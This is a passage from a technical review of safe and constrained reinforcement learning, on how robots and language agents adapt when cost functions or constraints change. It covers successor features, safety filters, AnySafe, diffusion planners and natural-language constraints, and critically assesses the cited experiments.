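The features also have to be detailed enough to distinguish hazardous steps from safe ones. Suppose they record only which room the robot is in, and a new hazard covers a tenth of one room. If the labelled steps are spread evenly, the best fit assigns a cost of 0.1 to every step in that room. A path that crosses the hazard in 10 steps then has a predicted cost of 1, though its true cost is 10. A 20-step path around the hazard has a predicted cost of 2, though its true cost is 0, so the robot would choose the path through the hazard.

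### Choosing among several stored policies

*Generalised policy improvement* uses successor features to get a better policy out of several old ones. For a new reward, the robot calculates what each action would earn if it followed each stored policy afterwards, and takes the action with the highest figure:

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\ \max_i\ Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

This can solve a problem that arises with a single stored policy. An earlier robot took a needless detour because its only policy turned left into a courtyard at the next junction. If it had also stored a policy that turns right there, it would have predicted that it could go straight on without taking any steps near people, and it would have skipped the detour.

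With exact predictions, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. With prediction errors of up to $\epsilon$, it can be worse than the best stored policy by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $40\epsilon$ at $\gamma=0.95$.

This guarantee covers a single reward and says nothing about a budget. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) add one in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*. They state the constraint as a minimum amount of safe behaviour, but in terms of cost their method, SFT-CoP, takes the action that maximises

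$$\max_i\ \big[\,Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_C^{\pi_i}(s,a)\,\big]$$

The old multiplier may be wrong for the new task, so SFT-CoP looks for a new one by repeating three steps:

1. It uses the new weights to estimate the total reward and cost of every stored policy.
2. It picks the stored policy with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
3. It raises $\lambda$ if that policy is over the budget and lowers it if the policy is under.

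The search needs no reinforcement learning on the new task. Feng and colleagues prove that $\lambda$ converges to the best multiplier for mixtures of the stored policies. (Their printed formula for step 3 compares the threshold with the policy's reward total, which looks like a misprint for its constraint total.) They also bound how far the combined policy can fall short in penalised reward. The bound grows with the error in $\lambda$, errors in the critics, and the distance between the new task and the most similar old one.

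For the delivery robot with routes A and B stored and a grass budget of 4, the search finds the correct multiplier, 2/3. But the two routes tie at that multiplier, which is the same problem that makes any fixed weighted sum fail. Because the action rule doesn't randomise, the robot always takes A or always takes B.

SFT-CoP repeats the search as the robot moves, because the best multiplier depends on the state. Each search uses the same threshold, regardless of how much cost the robot has already incurred. Under the algorithm as written, a robot with a budget of 4 could incur a cost of 3 and then plan to incur another 4.

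### When the stored policies are not enough

The proof assumes that some mixture of the stored policies meets the new constraint. Suppose the delivery robot has stored routes A and B, and now has to average at most 4 steps on grass and 2 near people. If it takes A with probability $x$ and B otherwise, the limits require

$$8x+2(1-x)\le 4\quad\text{and}\quad 6(1-x)\le 2$$

The robot meets the grass limit only if $x$ is at most 1/3 and the limit on people only if $x$ is at least 2/3, so no value of $x$ satisfies both. If it also used route C, it could meet both limits and earn 6.86.

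The search for multipliers cannot converge in this case. Routes A and B each use a total of 8 steps of the two kinds, and the two budgets add up to 6. With either route, every update therefore raises the sum of the two multipliers by at least twice the step size.

Generalised policy improvement could still find C by accident. If C starts with one unusual turn and there are no choices after it, the stored successor features may include an estimate for that turn. With very large multipliers, the robot would then take C every time, which is safe but earns only 3. If C requires two unusual turns in a row, no stored policy makes the second one, so none of the predictions describes C.

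### Tests of SFT-CoP

Feng and colleagues tested SFT-CoP on three simulated problems, with ten runs of each:

- In Four-Room, an agent on a 13 × 13 grid collects objects and avoids traps. It faces 128 tasks in sequence, and the value of each type of object changes between tasks.
- In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to reach four goals in turn while avoiding unsafe regions.
- In a task based on Safety Gym, a robot with 77 state variables gets different rewards for two buttons in each of four tasks. One of the buttons is inside a trap.

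SFT-CoP generally had the fewest failures among the transfer methods, which included one that subtracted the cost from the reward. It also did much better than CPO and a Lagrangian method that learned each task without transfer. Part of that advantage reflects the short training time. Each task allowed 100,000 steps, but CPO needed about 350,000 to learn a safe policy for Reacher.

In Four-Room, searching for the multiplier led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1, and searching less frequently led to more failures. Most of the remaining failures seem to have come from random exploration, because they almost stopped when Feng and colleagues switched exploration off after task 64.

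In all three problems, the rewards changed but the traps and unsafe regions stayed in place. The results therefore show that old policies help with a new reward under an old constraint. SFT-CoP's formulas allow a new cost function, but these experiments did not test one. The main thresholds permitted very little cost, which is close to the extreme case where a high enough fixed penalty works. Feng and colleagues also tried other thresholds in Four-Room, and the number of failures fell as the threshold tightened.

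### SafeDSR: moving the hazard

Girstl and colleagues did change the cost function. Their method, SafeDSR (Safe Deep Successor Representation), learns the features as well as their totals:

1. A feature network turns each state and action into 128 numbers. It learns by predicting the reward and cost from them and by reconstructing the original state and action. It stops learning after 50,000 steps.
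2. A successor network predicts the discounted totals of these features.
3. Two sets of weights turn the totals into predicted reward and predicted cost.
4. The robot takes the action with the highest predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times predicted cost. After an early period of heavier exploration, it picks a random action a quarter of the time.

The first experiments compared SafeDSR with other methods on floor plans with one, two and three rooms, keeping the cost function fixed. Each method trained for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds and a budget of 5. The table shows how many times the robot reached the goal within budget during training, averaged over the middle half of the runs. SafeDQN, the paper's own baseline, learns the penalised reward with a single network. The other eleven methods, including CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, come from a public software library.

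| Floor plan | SafeDSR | SafeDQN | Best of 11 other methods | SafeDSR's mean final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One room | 3,792 | 8,164 | 6,899 | 5.4 |
| Two rooms | 2,138 | 98 | 9 | 3.5 |
| Three rooms | 682 | Under 1 | 0 | 26.0 |

SafeDSR was well ahead with two or three rooms, but its final cost with three rooms was far over budget, mostly because of a few bad runs. Without the highest and lowest quarters of the runs, the average cost falls to 5.8, which is still above the budget of 5. Girstl and colleagues nevertheless write that SafeDSR's average cost stayed below the budget in environments with several rooms.

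The comparison favours SafeDSR in other ways. Girstl and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned it for this study but ran the library's methods with default settings. They suspect that many of those methods failed because they explored too little. SafeDQN explored as much as SafeDSR, so they attribute the difference between the two mainly to successor features. But SafeDSR also made ten updates at each training step and had a larger replay buffer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of successor features. SafeDQN improved considerably with two rooms when it trained for longer.

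For the test of a changed constraint, the robot trained with a diamond-shaped hazard. Girstl and colleagues then replaced the diamond with a square, which left only one safe line along the top and one along the bottom. Adaptation had three stages:

1. They refitted the weights for reward and cost and left everything else alone.
2. They let the multiplier adjust for 100,000 steps.
3. They trained the successor network, the weights and the multiplier together for another 100,000 steps.

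After the first stage, the robot's paths had already shifted to suit the square. Further training helped most when the feature network had received random observations from the whole floor plan beforehand.

They repeated the test with an inverted diamond, the swap of safe and unsafe areas discussed earlier. New weights generally helped again, and the robot still found a way to the goal. Agents without the extra observations sometimes got worse in the later stages. The suspected cause was poor features for places they had learned to avoid, but the listed settings are evidence against this. The feature network stopped learning at 50,000 steps, and the penalty that taught the robot to avoid hazards began only at 100,000.

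The adaptation results are mainly pictures of paths. Girstl and colleagues argue that success rates are hard to compare between hazard shapes, because a shape that blocks the whole route makes success impossible. A policy trained from scratch on the square would have shown what success rate was achievable there, but they don't report one. Even in the third stage, they only continued training the existing networks. The experiment therefore shows that SafeDSR can adapt, but not how much time it saves.

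The test also used a simpler multiplier update, which raised the multiplier by 0.01 after an episode over budget and lowered it by 0.01 after any other episode. The multiplier stops drifting when half the episodes are over budget, whatever their average cost, so the update no longer enforces an average cost of 5.

SafeDSR compares a few discrete actions directly, so a robot arm with continuous controls would need a separate policy network, which Girstl and colleagues leave to future work. The state here was just two coordinates, and they warn that features whose weighted sums match the reward and cost are harder to learn in more complex environments.

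### Learning policies for many rewards in advance

SFT-CoP depends on a stored set of useful policies. *Forward-backward representations* instead learn policies for a very wide range of rewards before the designer has specified any. They are trained on a log of varied behaviour with no reward or cost labels.

Each policy in this family has its own vector $z$, typically a few dozen numbers. Write $M^z$ for the table of how often policy $\pi_z$ will visit each place from each starting point. The method approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones:

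$$M^z\approx F_z^\top B$$

The forward part $F_z$ depends on the policy and where it starts, and the backward part $B$ depends only on the place visited. If the list $R$ gives the reward of every place, the expected return is $M^zR\approx F_z^\top BR$, which depends on the reward only through the short vector $BR$. Training makes each $\pi_z$ the best policy for the reward that $z$ encodes, so for a new reward the designer calculates $z=BR$ and can use $\pi_z$ immediately. If the factorisation is exact, this policy is optimal for any bounded reward.

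In practice a few dozen numbers cannot encode every reward. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual method can fit the many ordinary states well and the few important ones badly, because it picks the $z$ that best reproduces the reward on average over the log. The paper's alternative also widens the gap between high-reward and low-reward states, and it improved performance on 42 of 45 tasks in a humanoid benchmark.

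Safety costs could have the same problem, because hazards are often rare. The remedy would work less well for them, because a budget depends on the actual size of the costs, not only their order.

### Why a constraint is harder than a new reward

If $z_r$ and $z_c$ encode the reward and the cost separately, then for a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ the vector $z_r-\lambda z_c$ encodes the penalised reward $r-\lambda c$. The designer therefore has a policy for every multiplier in advance, but doesn't know which multiplier to use.

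The learned representations can help with the search, because $F_z^\top z_c$ predicts each policy's cost without running it. But the delivery robot's tie remains, and no multiplier gives an average of 4 grass steps. The designer could keep the vectors for routes A and B and use A for a third of deliveries, if the predicted costs are accurate.

In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) look for a single policy that randomises its actions, and they add a bonus for randomness during training. The direction of $z$ still encodes the task, and its length now sets how random the policy is. The policy picks actions uniformly at random at length 0 and is deterministic at length 1.

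If training is exact and the vectors are long enough, this family contains a nearly optimal policy for any objective that is a smooth function of the occupancy measure. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that policy, so Bagatella and colleagues try 1,024 random vectors, estimate which states each policy would visit, and run the policy with the best estimated score.

One test of a constrained task used a toy environment where the agent makes a single move to any point and stays there. The agent should be near a goal point as often as possible, but less than 90% of the time. A deterministic policy either always puts the agent near the goal, which breaks the limit, or never does, which earns no reward.

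Ordinary forward-backward representations scored 0, where 1 is the best possible score. Soft FB scored 0.65 with a separately trained generative model to predict where each policy would go, and 0 without it. The experiment had three random seeds and a 95% confidence interval of ±0.52, so the positive result is very uncertain.

In four larger simulations, a robot had to move quickly in one direction but also spend some time moving backwards. Soft FB showed no clear advantage here:

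| Environment | Ordinary method | Soft FB |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.23 ± 0.32 | 0.17 ± 0.19 |
| Cheetah | 0.14 ± 0.18 | 0.23 ± 0.07 |
| Quadruped | 0.04 ± 0.06 | 0.07 ± 0.06 |
| Maze | 0.53 ± 0.24 | 0.57 ± 0.14 |

Both columns use the generative model. Bagatella and colleagues suggest that deterministic policies may be good enough in some of these environments. This is likely for the constraint they chose, because a robot can run forwards most of the time and backwards occasionally without choosing randomly. Neither constraint was a safety cost, and we can learn little about avoiding hazards from a constraint on moving backwards.

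### Exploring once, before any cost is known

A designer can also keep a model of the dynamics and calculate a new policy whenever the constraint changes. If the dynamics are known, the designer only has to solve the linear programme again. Otherwise, the robot must first learn the dynamics everywhere it might have to go under a future constraint.

Miryoosefi and Jin (2021) analyse this approach in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In an exploration phase, the robot ignores reward and cost and heads for states and actions it has rarely tried. The designer then labels the recorded steps, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

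1. It uses the records to calculate a nearly optimal policy for the current weights on the reward and the constraints.
2. It runs this policy for one episode and measures the totals.
3. It adjusts the weights according to how far the totals miss the target.

The algorithm returns an equal mixture of all the policies from step 1. This is a Lagrangian method in which planning replaces most of the training, and the mixture provides the randomisation that a single set of weights cannot. Because the algorithm plans with the dynamics, it can also find routes that no earlier policy used, such as C.

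Miryoosefi and Jin prove that, with high probability, the result is within $\epsilon$ of the best reward and exceeds the constraints by at most $\epsilon$. For an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and $m$ constraints, a sufficient number of episodes is proportional to

$$\frac{\min(m,S)\,H^4SA}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{H^3S^2A}{\epsilon}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 cells, four moves, 20-step episodes, one constraint and an allowed error of one step, the expression is 384 million. It is a worst-case guarantee, so a real robot might need far fewer episodes, but the number shows why the result does not provide a practical recipe.

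Nearly all these episodes belong to the exploration phase. Step 2 uses only about $H^2/\epsilon^2$ live episodes, or 400 in the example, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The exploration phase never uses the reward or cost, so the designer can relabel the same records for a later constraint and repeat only the part that takes fewer episodes.

The formula applies to environments small enough to list every state. A second result covers environments of any size if the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are all linear in a known set of $k$ features. The number of episodes is then proportional to $k^3H^6/\epsilon^2$, which is 64 billion for ten features and the same 20-step episodes. Camera images do not come with such features, and the theorem does not cover features learned by a network.

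The exploration phase is also not guaranteed to be safe. To learn the dynamics everywhere, the robot has to visit places that a later constraint may forbid. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a real robot would need some other protection while it explores.

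## Constraints supplied at run time

*Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) defines a *safety filter* as a component that monitors the actions of a decision-making module and intervenes only when necessary to prevent failure. The task policy proposes each action, and the filter either passes it on or replaces it. The task policy's weights stay the same, so a designer with a new constraint could keep the policy and change only the filter.

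### How a filter intervenes

A filter has to act before any cost appears. Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at three cells per step and can reduce its speed by one cell per step each time. If it brakes now, it moves two more cells, then one, then stops, so it needs three free cells. With five free cells ahead, it is still safe. If it keeps its speed for one more step, only two free cells will be left and it will hit the wall whatever it does next, so the filter has to brake now.

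*Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability* turns this into a general calculation. Let $\ell(s)$ be a safety margin, which is positive in safe states and negative in failures. The safety value of a state is

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it does its best to stay safe from now on. If the margin is the number of free cells, the robot's safety value is $5-3=2$ now and $2-3=-1$ after another step at full speed. The filter allows an action if the next state has a positive value. Otherwise it uses a *fallback policy*, which picks the action with the highest safety value.

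A cost critic adds up costs over time, but this value takes the minimum, so a single failure counts as much as ten. A filter therefore suits limits that apply at every step, but it has no natural way to allow the delivery robot an average of 4 grass steps.

The safety value depends on the failure set through $\ell$, so an ordinary filter works for only one failure set. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) notes that a fixed filter would certify one track geometry, one friction coefficient and one disturbance model. If the hazard moves, the designer does not have to retrain the task policy, but the filter needs a new safety value and a new fallback policy.

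Even so, the filter doesn't depend on the reward and can protect any task policy. But a new filter can take a lot of computation. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), the exact calculation does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, while the Safety-Gymnasium tasks have more than 40. The paper therefore uses filters learned with reinforcement learning. The learned safety values had no formal guarantee, but they greatly reduced violations.

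A designer can avoid retraining by giving the filter a description of the problem as an extra input. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* does this with the track boundaries, friction and disturbances. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) infer hidden properties such as friction while the robot moves, but their cost function stays fixed.

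### AnySafe: a constraint given as a picture

Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user specify a constraint with a photograph of what should not happen. For a robot that sweeps sweets across a table, the picture might show the sweets in a forbidden corner. Preparing the filter takes four steps:

1. A *world model* learns from recorded images and actions. It compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state $z$, and predicts how each action will change it.
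2. A smaller network, the projector, converts latent states into a form $\tilde z$ in which similar positions give similar numbers. It learns from pairs of images labelled with the positions of the car or the objects.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the safety value and the fallback policy inside the world model. Each simulated run treats a random image from the data as the forbidden outcome.
4. A calibration step sets how similar a state must be to the forbidden image to count as a failure.

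At run time, the encoder turns the user's picture into a latent state $z_c$. The safety margin is the negative similarity between the current state and the picture:

$$\ell(z;z_c)=-\,\mathrm{sim}(\tilde z,\tilde z_c)$$

The similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and a state is a failure if its margin is at most a threshold $\delta$.

Step 4 uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. The designer collects pairs of images that the user considers equally bad and sorts their margins. With 99 such pairs and an allowed error rate $\alpha$ of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest margin. If a new equally bad pair comes from the same source, the similarity measure will classify its images as similar with a probability of at least 90%.

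The designer can also change the threshold without retraining. Subtracting $\delta$ from every margin subtracts $\delta$ from every safety value, because the minimum and the maximum both shift by $\delta$. The designer can therefore resize the forbidden region as easily as they can change the budget of a budget-conditioned policy.

### Tests with a car and a robot arm

The first tests used a simulated car that moved at a fixed speed of 1 m/s and could only steer. The forbidden region was a circle with a radius of 0.5 m. Agrawal and colleagues tested AnySafe with 50 constraint images and compared it with filters trained for a single circle in the middle of the area and tested only on that circle.

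The paper's precision figures imply that its "positives" are safe states, so its false positive rate is the share of unsafe states that a filter wrongly accepts. The last column shows how often the fallback policy avoided the circle from starting states where avoiding it was possible.

| Filter | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states accepted | Fallback runs without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One circle, learned from failure labels | 4.1% | 97.1% | 90.8% |
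| One circle, using similarity | 8.0% | 97.2% | 90.4% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 96.6% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe with nine typical constraints | 22.1% | 91.2% | 90.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 99.1% | 83.6% |

AnySafe accepted twice as many unsafe states as the filter trained on failure labels. A filter that used similarity for a single circular constraint accepted almost as many, so nearly all the additional errors came from measuring danger by similarity rather than from handling many constraints.

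The fourth row shows how much AnySafe depends on the variety of its training constraints. The version in that row was trained with only nine typical latent states as constraints, and it replaced each new picture with the nearest of the nine. It accepted nearly three times as many unsafe states as the full version. Part of the difference must come from the replacement, because the filter was enforcing a slightly different constraint from the one in the picture.

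Agrawal and colleagues also calibrated the same filter for circles with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m. The car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, so the filter adjusted to the size of the circle. Each average was larger than the radius, but about one fallback run in ten still entered the circle.

In the hardware test, a person steered a Franka robot arm that swept small objects with a brush. Agrawal and colleagues recorded 30 sweeps towards different forbidden regions and replayed them with a filter on. With AnySafe, the objects were too close to the forbidden region less than 2% of the time. The test compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each trained for one region, and assigned each picture of a forbidden region to one of them. These filters often failed because many pictures showed places that none of them covered. In one example, AnySafe recognised a region between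 two of the trained ones, and all three fixed filters missed it.

That comparison shows that three fixed filters can't replace an adjustable one, but not how AnySafe compares with a filter trained specifically for the new region. The car experiment is a better test of that.

### What the calibration does not cover

The conformal guarantee applies to the similarity measure, but the filter applies the threshold to the learned safety value. The similarity measure only indicates whether the present state resembles the forbidden picture, while the safety value is a prediction of whether failure is still avoidable, and reinforcement learning can produce inaccurate predictions. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the errors are small. The car's fallback failures suggest the errors are not always small, since each run started from a state where failure was avoidable.

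*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses part of this problem by adjusting the threshold while the robot operates. After each step, its method compares the learned safety value for the previous state with an updated value based on the new observation, and uses the difference to adapt the threshold. The guarantee limits the average rate of actions that the learned value function rates as unsafe, so actions it wrongly rates as safe are not counted.

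The pictures can also specify a narrower range of constraints than the name AnySafe suggests. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the method adapts only to images like those in the world model's training data. The projector also learned similarity from positions, so a picture can specify where the sweets must not go, but a picture of a broken sweet would probably convey only its location. To forbid breakage, the designer would need new labels, a new projector and a newly trained filter.

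### Steering a diffusion planner

While a filter corrects one action at a time, a *diffusion planner* generates a sequence of future states and actions. It starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, using a network that has learned from a log what real trajectories look like. *Guidance* adjusts each step so that the finished plan also has a high reward or a low cost. The robot carries out the first few actions and then plans again.

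Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reward and cost should guide the plan in different ways, because a cost limit rules trajectories out while reward only ranks those that remain. Their method, SDGD, aims to sample a trajectory $\tau$ with probability

$$p(\tau\,|\,l)\ \propto\ p_\beta(\tau)\ \mathbf{1}[C(\tau)\le l]\ \exp(\lambda R(\tau))$$

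where $p_\beta$ is the distribution of logged trajectories, $l$ is the cost limit and $\lambda$ sets the influence of reward. If the delivery robot's log contains routes A, B and C equally often, a limit of 4 grass steps rules out A. With $\lambda=1$, the planner would choose B 95% of the time and C otherwise. Like CDT, it misses the better mixture of A and B.

In practice, the cost limit is an input to the network. During training, the network learns to remove noise both with this input and without it. The planner then exaggerates the difference between the two:

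$$\text{direction}=(1+w)\,s(\tau,l)-w\,s(\tau,\varnothing)+\lambda\,\nabla R(\tau)$$

Here $s(\tau,l)$ is the change to the plan that the network outputs with the limit as input, $s(\tau,\varnothing)$ is the change it outputs without the limit, and $w$ controls the exaggeration. The last term pushes the plan towards higher predicted reward.

That push can undo the limit's effect, because logged trajectories with high reward often have high cost too. Chen and colleagues therefore change the training data for the reward predictor. If a trajectory incurs any cost in its first few steps, which the robot would execute before it can replan, they subtract a penalty from its reward large enough to rank it below every trajectory without such a cost.

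Chen and colleagues tested SDGD on all 38 DSRL tasks with a cost limit of 10. It stayed within the limit on 36, compared with 21 for CAPS and 16 for CDT. The comparison leaves out BC-Safe, which did about as well in Hu and colleagues' tests but must be retrained for each cost limit. On four tasks, Chen and colleagues also used a single trained model with limits of 10, 20 and 30, and its cost stayed below each limit.

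In another test, the limit changed from 1 to 3 to 10 within an episode, and SDGD earned more reward as the limit rose. The limit only loosened, which is easier to handle than tightening. SDGD also makes only about two decisions per second on a professional graphics card, which would be too few for a fast-moving robot.

All these tests changed the budget but kept the same cost function. A new cost function would affect both parts of SDGD, because the cost totals that train the planning network and the penalties in the reward predictor's data would both be wrong. The designer would have to relabel the log and retrain both networks.

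Another type of planner uses a separate network to predict cost and pushes the plan towards lower predicted cost. A designer could replace the cost predictor and keep the rest. However, Chen and colleagues found that such predictors are unreliable on half-finished plans, which still contain a lot of noise. They also built a reversed version of SDGD, in which the cost pushed the plan and the reward was the input, and it exceeded the cost limit on all five tasks they report. The design that would adapt more easily to a new cost function was therefore less safe in their tests.

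### HazardWorld: constraints written in words

Pictures and cost limits can express only some constraints. A sentence can name a hazard, set a distance or make one rule depend on an earlier event. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, introduced HazardWorld to test whether agents can follow such sentences. In its grid version, an agent collects objects on a 13 × 13 map with lava, water and grass. The constraints come in three kinds:

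- Budgetary constraints limit the number of visits, such as at most five steps on lava.
- Relational constraints set a minimum distance from something.
- Sequential constraints take effect after an event, such as a ban on water once the agent has walked on grass.

Paid volunteers on a crowdsourcing site wrote 984 sentences for the grid and 2,381 for a version based on Safety Gym.

Yang and colleagues' agent consists of an *interpreter* and a policy network. The interpreter takes the sentence and the agent's view of the surrounding 7 × 7 cells as input, marks the cells that the sentence forbids, and predicts how many visits it allows. The policy network then receives the view, the marks and the number of violations so far, and chooses an action. The policy can therefore learn to avoid marked cells, whatever they contain.

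The interpreter and the policy are trained separately. The interpreter learns first, from the many rule violations of an agent that moves at random. The policy is then trained with a constrained algorithm that uses the interpreter's marks as costs.

For the main test, Yang and colleagues held out a fifth of the sentences and changed the reward, so that a key once worth 3 points now lost the agent 3. They trained the policy further on the new reward without any cost signal, and it had fewer constraint violations than a single network that received the text and the view together. But the new sentences described the same set of possible constraints as the training sentences, so the test shows that the agent can understand new wording without showing whether it can obey a new constraint.

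Without such an agent, according to the paper, one would have to retrain the policy "from scratch". In context, this refers to learning a new task under the old constraints, whereas this report is about retraining when the constraints change.

In a second test, Yang and colleagues trained the policy with one constraint at a time, then gave the agent several at once by adding up the interpreter's marks for each. With no further training, it earned more reward and violated fewer constraints than the single network. This test did add constraints without retraining, but only for hazards the interpreter had already learned to recognise. The policy might well obey a sentence banning sand if something marked the right cells, but this interpreter has never learned to recognise sand.

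### Using pretrained language models

A language model could help an agent interpret a constraint about sand, for example, because it was trained on text that mentions sand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses two language models. GPT-3.5 condenses the user's constraint to its essential meaning, and a smaller model encodes the result as a vector. The smaller model also encodes a description of what the agent is doing, which is written using a template. If the two vectors are similar enough, the step has a cost of 1, and otherwise the cost is 0.

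The method needs no hand-written cost function. After Lou and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model, it found 98% of violations on the grid task, and about 90% of the violations it reported were real. Using GPT-3.5 to shorten the constraints reduced the agent's violations on one map from 6.8 to 3.2 per episode.

Similarity of meaning is still a crude test. "Stay off the lava" and "stay on the lava" are both about lava, so both could be similar to a description of an agent standing on it. A cost of 0 or 1 per step also can't express a rule that depends on the order of events unless the description mentions the earlier event.

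Lou and colleagues then trained the policy on the predicted costs, using PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The policy also received the encoded constraint as an input. Each task had 20 constraints, and every episode used one of them. The language models removed the need to write 20 cost functions, but the policy still had to learn from all 20 constraints by trial and error. The experiments measure how well the policy satisfies constraints from this set. For a constraint outside the set, the cost prediction might work immediately while the policy fails to satisfy the constraint.

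*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a safety filter that takes its constraint in words. Its safety critic receives both the camera image and the constraint, so it can rate the same scene as safe under one constraint and dangerous under another. If the task policy proposes an unsafe action, the filter searches for the most similar action that the critic rates as safe. As with AnySafe, one network has to learn safety values for a range of constraints before the user specifies one.

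### Language models as the agents

A language model can also be the agent under the constraint. The state is then the conversation so far, each action adds a piece of text, and the cost measures harmful output. Language models are usually trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a reward model is trained on people's judgements to predict which answers they prefer. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, describe a variant called Safe RLHF, which trains the language model to maximise a learned measure of helpfulness while keeping a separate learned measure of harm below a threshold.

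Chua and colleagues count it as an advantage that the trained model internalises its constraints, but this also makes the constraints difficult to change. Suppose a company trains an assistant under a cost model that penalises detailed advice on drug doses, and a hospital then wants to use the assistant. Raising the cost threshold would permit more harm of every kind. To permit only dose advice, the company would need a new cost model, probably with new human judgements, and would then have to retrain the assistant against it. Because helpfulness and harm are modelled separately, the company can keep its helpfulness model, which saves some work.

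The alternative is to train the model to follow a safety policy supplied as text, which the hospital could then edit without changing the weights. This moves the constraint from the weights to the input, as in HazardWorld, and raises the same question of whether the training policies differed enough for the model to learn to read a policy, or whether it learned only the rules that most of them shared. A good test would use a policy that permits something every training policy banned, since a model that ignores the text would fail.

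Chua and colleagues go further and propose inferring the constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour. They tested this on a small text-based navigation task in which the danger zones changed, and report fewer violations after the change. Their experiment is a proof of concept and does not involve a large conversational model.

### When the task policy knows only one route

Even a perfect filter can prevent a robot from doing its job. If the delivery robot has learned to take route A every time and the user now bans grass, the filter stops the robot at the edge of the lawn. The task policy keeps selecting the forward action, and the filter keeps blocking it. The robot obeys the constraint but never delivers anything, although route C would give it a reward of 3. The filter can't redirect the robot to route C because it has information only about which states are dangerous, not about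 deliveries.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports a filter that kept a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag but also kept it from lifting the bag. The paper attributes this partly to training filters only on whether a state is a failure, which leaves them unable to rank actions by safety until the last moment. It proposes a margin that changes smoothly, so that the filter can compare similar actions and make a small correction early. This helps when a small correction is enough, but the delivery robot would have to choose a different turn long before it reaches the lawn.

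One solution is to train the task policy with the filter switched on, as *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* does. The policy can then learn which routes the filter allows, and the filter reduces violations during training. But the policy must still be retrained for the new constraint, even if the filter was not.

A system that plans at run time can instead look for another route. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a robot that handles objects on a table has a library of written safety rules. A small network selects the rules that apply to the task and scene, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 writes a plan that should follow them. A second model, the inspector, checks the plan. If the inspector finds a problem, it corrects the list of rules and GPT-5.5 writes a new plan. After three failures, the robot asks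 a person for help.

In one demonstration, the robot had to put a ball into a pot, but a bottle was in the way. Following the safety-aware plan, the robot moved the bottle first, then finished the task, whereas a filter could only have stopped the arm near the bottle.

Adding a sentence to the library takes no training, but the system also has to select that sentence when it applies. On 150 new combinations of task and scene, the selection network found only 37% of the relevant rules, and it selected exactly the right set in four cases. Picking the rules whose wording was closest to the task found 24%, so learning helped, but the first plan still lacked most of the relevant rules.

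The inspector has to make up for this. The best of three versions judged 97.7% of plans correctly in scenes it had not seen, and gave a completely correct set of changes for 67% of the bad plans it caught. All three versions had first been trained further on inspection examples from other scenes.

Wu and colleagues also let the whole system learn from 50 scenes in groups of ten, testing it on each group before it learned from that group. People judged the final plan both safe and complete in 30% of the first group, then 40%, 20%, 20% and 50%. The rise from the first group to the last is a difference of two scenes. Half the plans in the last group still failed, even though the system could add rules and replan as it went.
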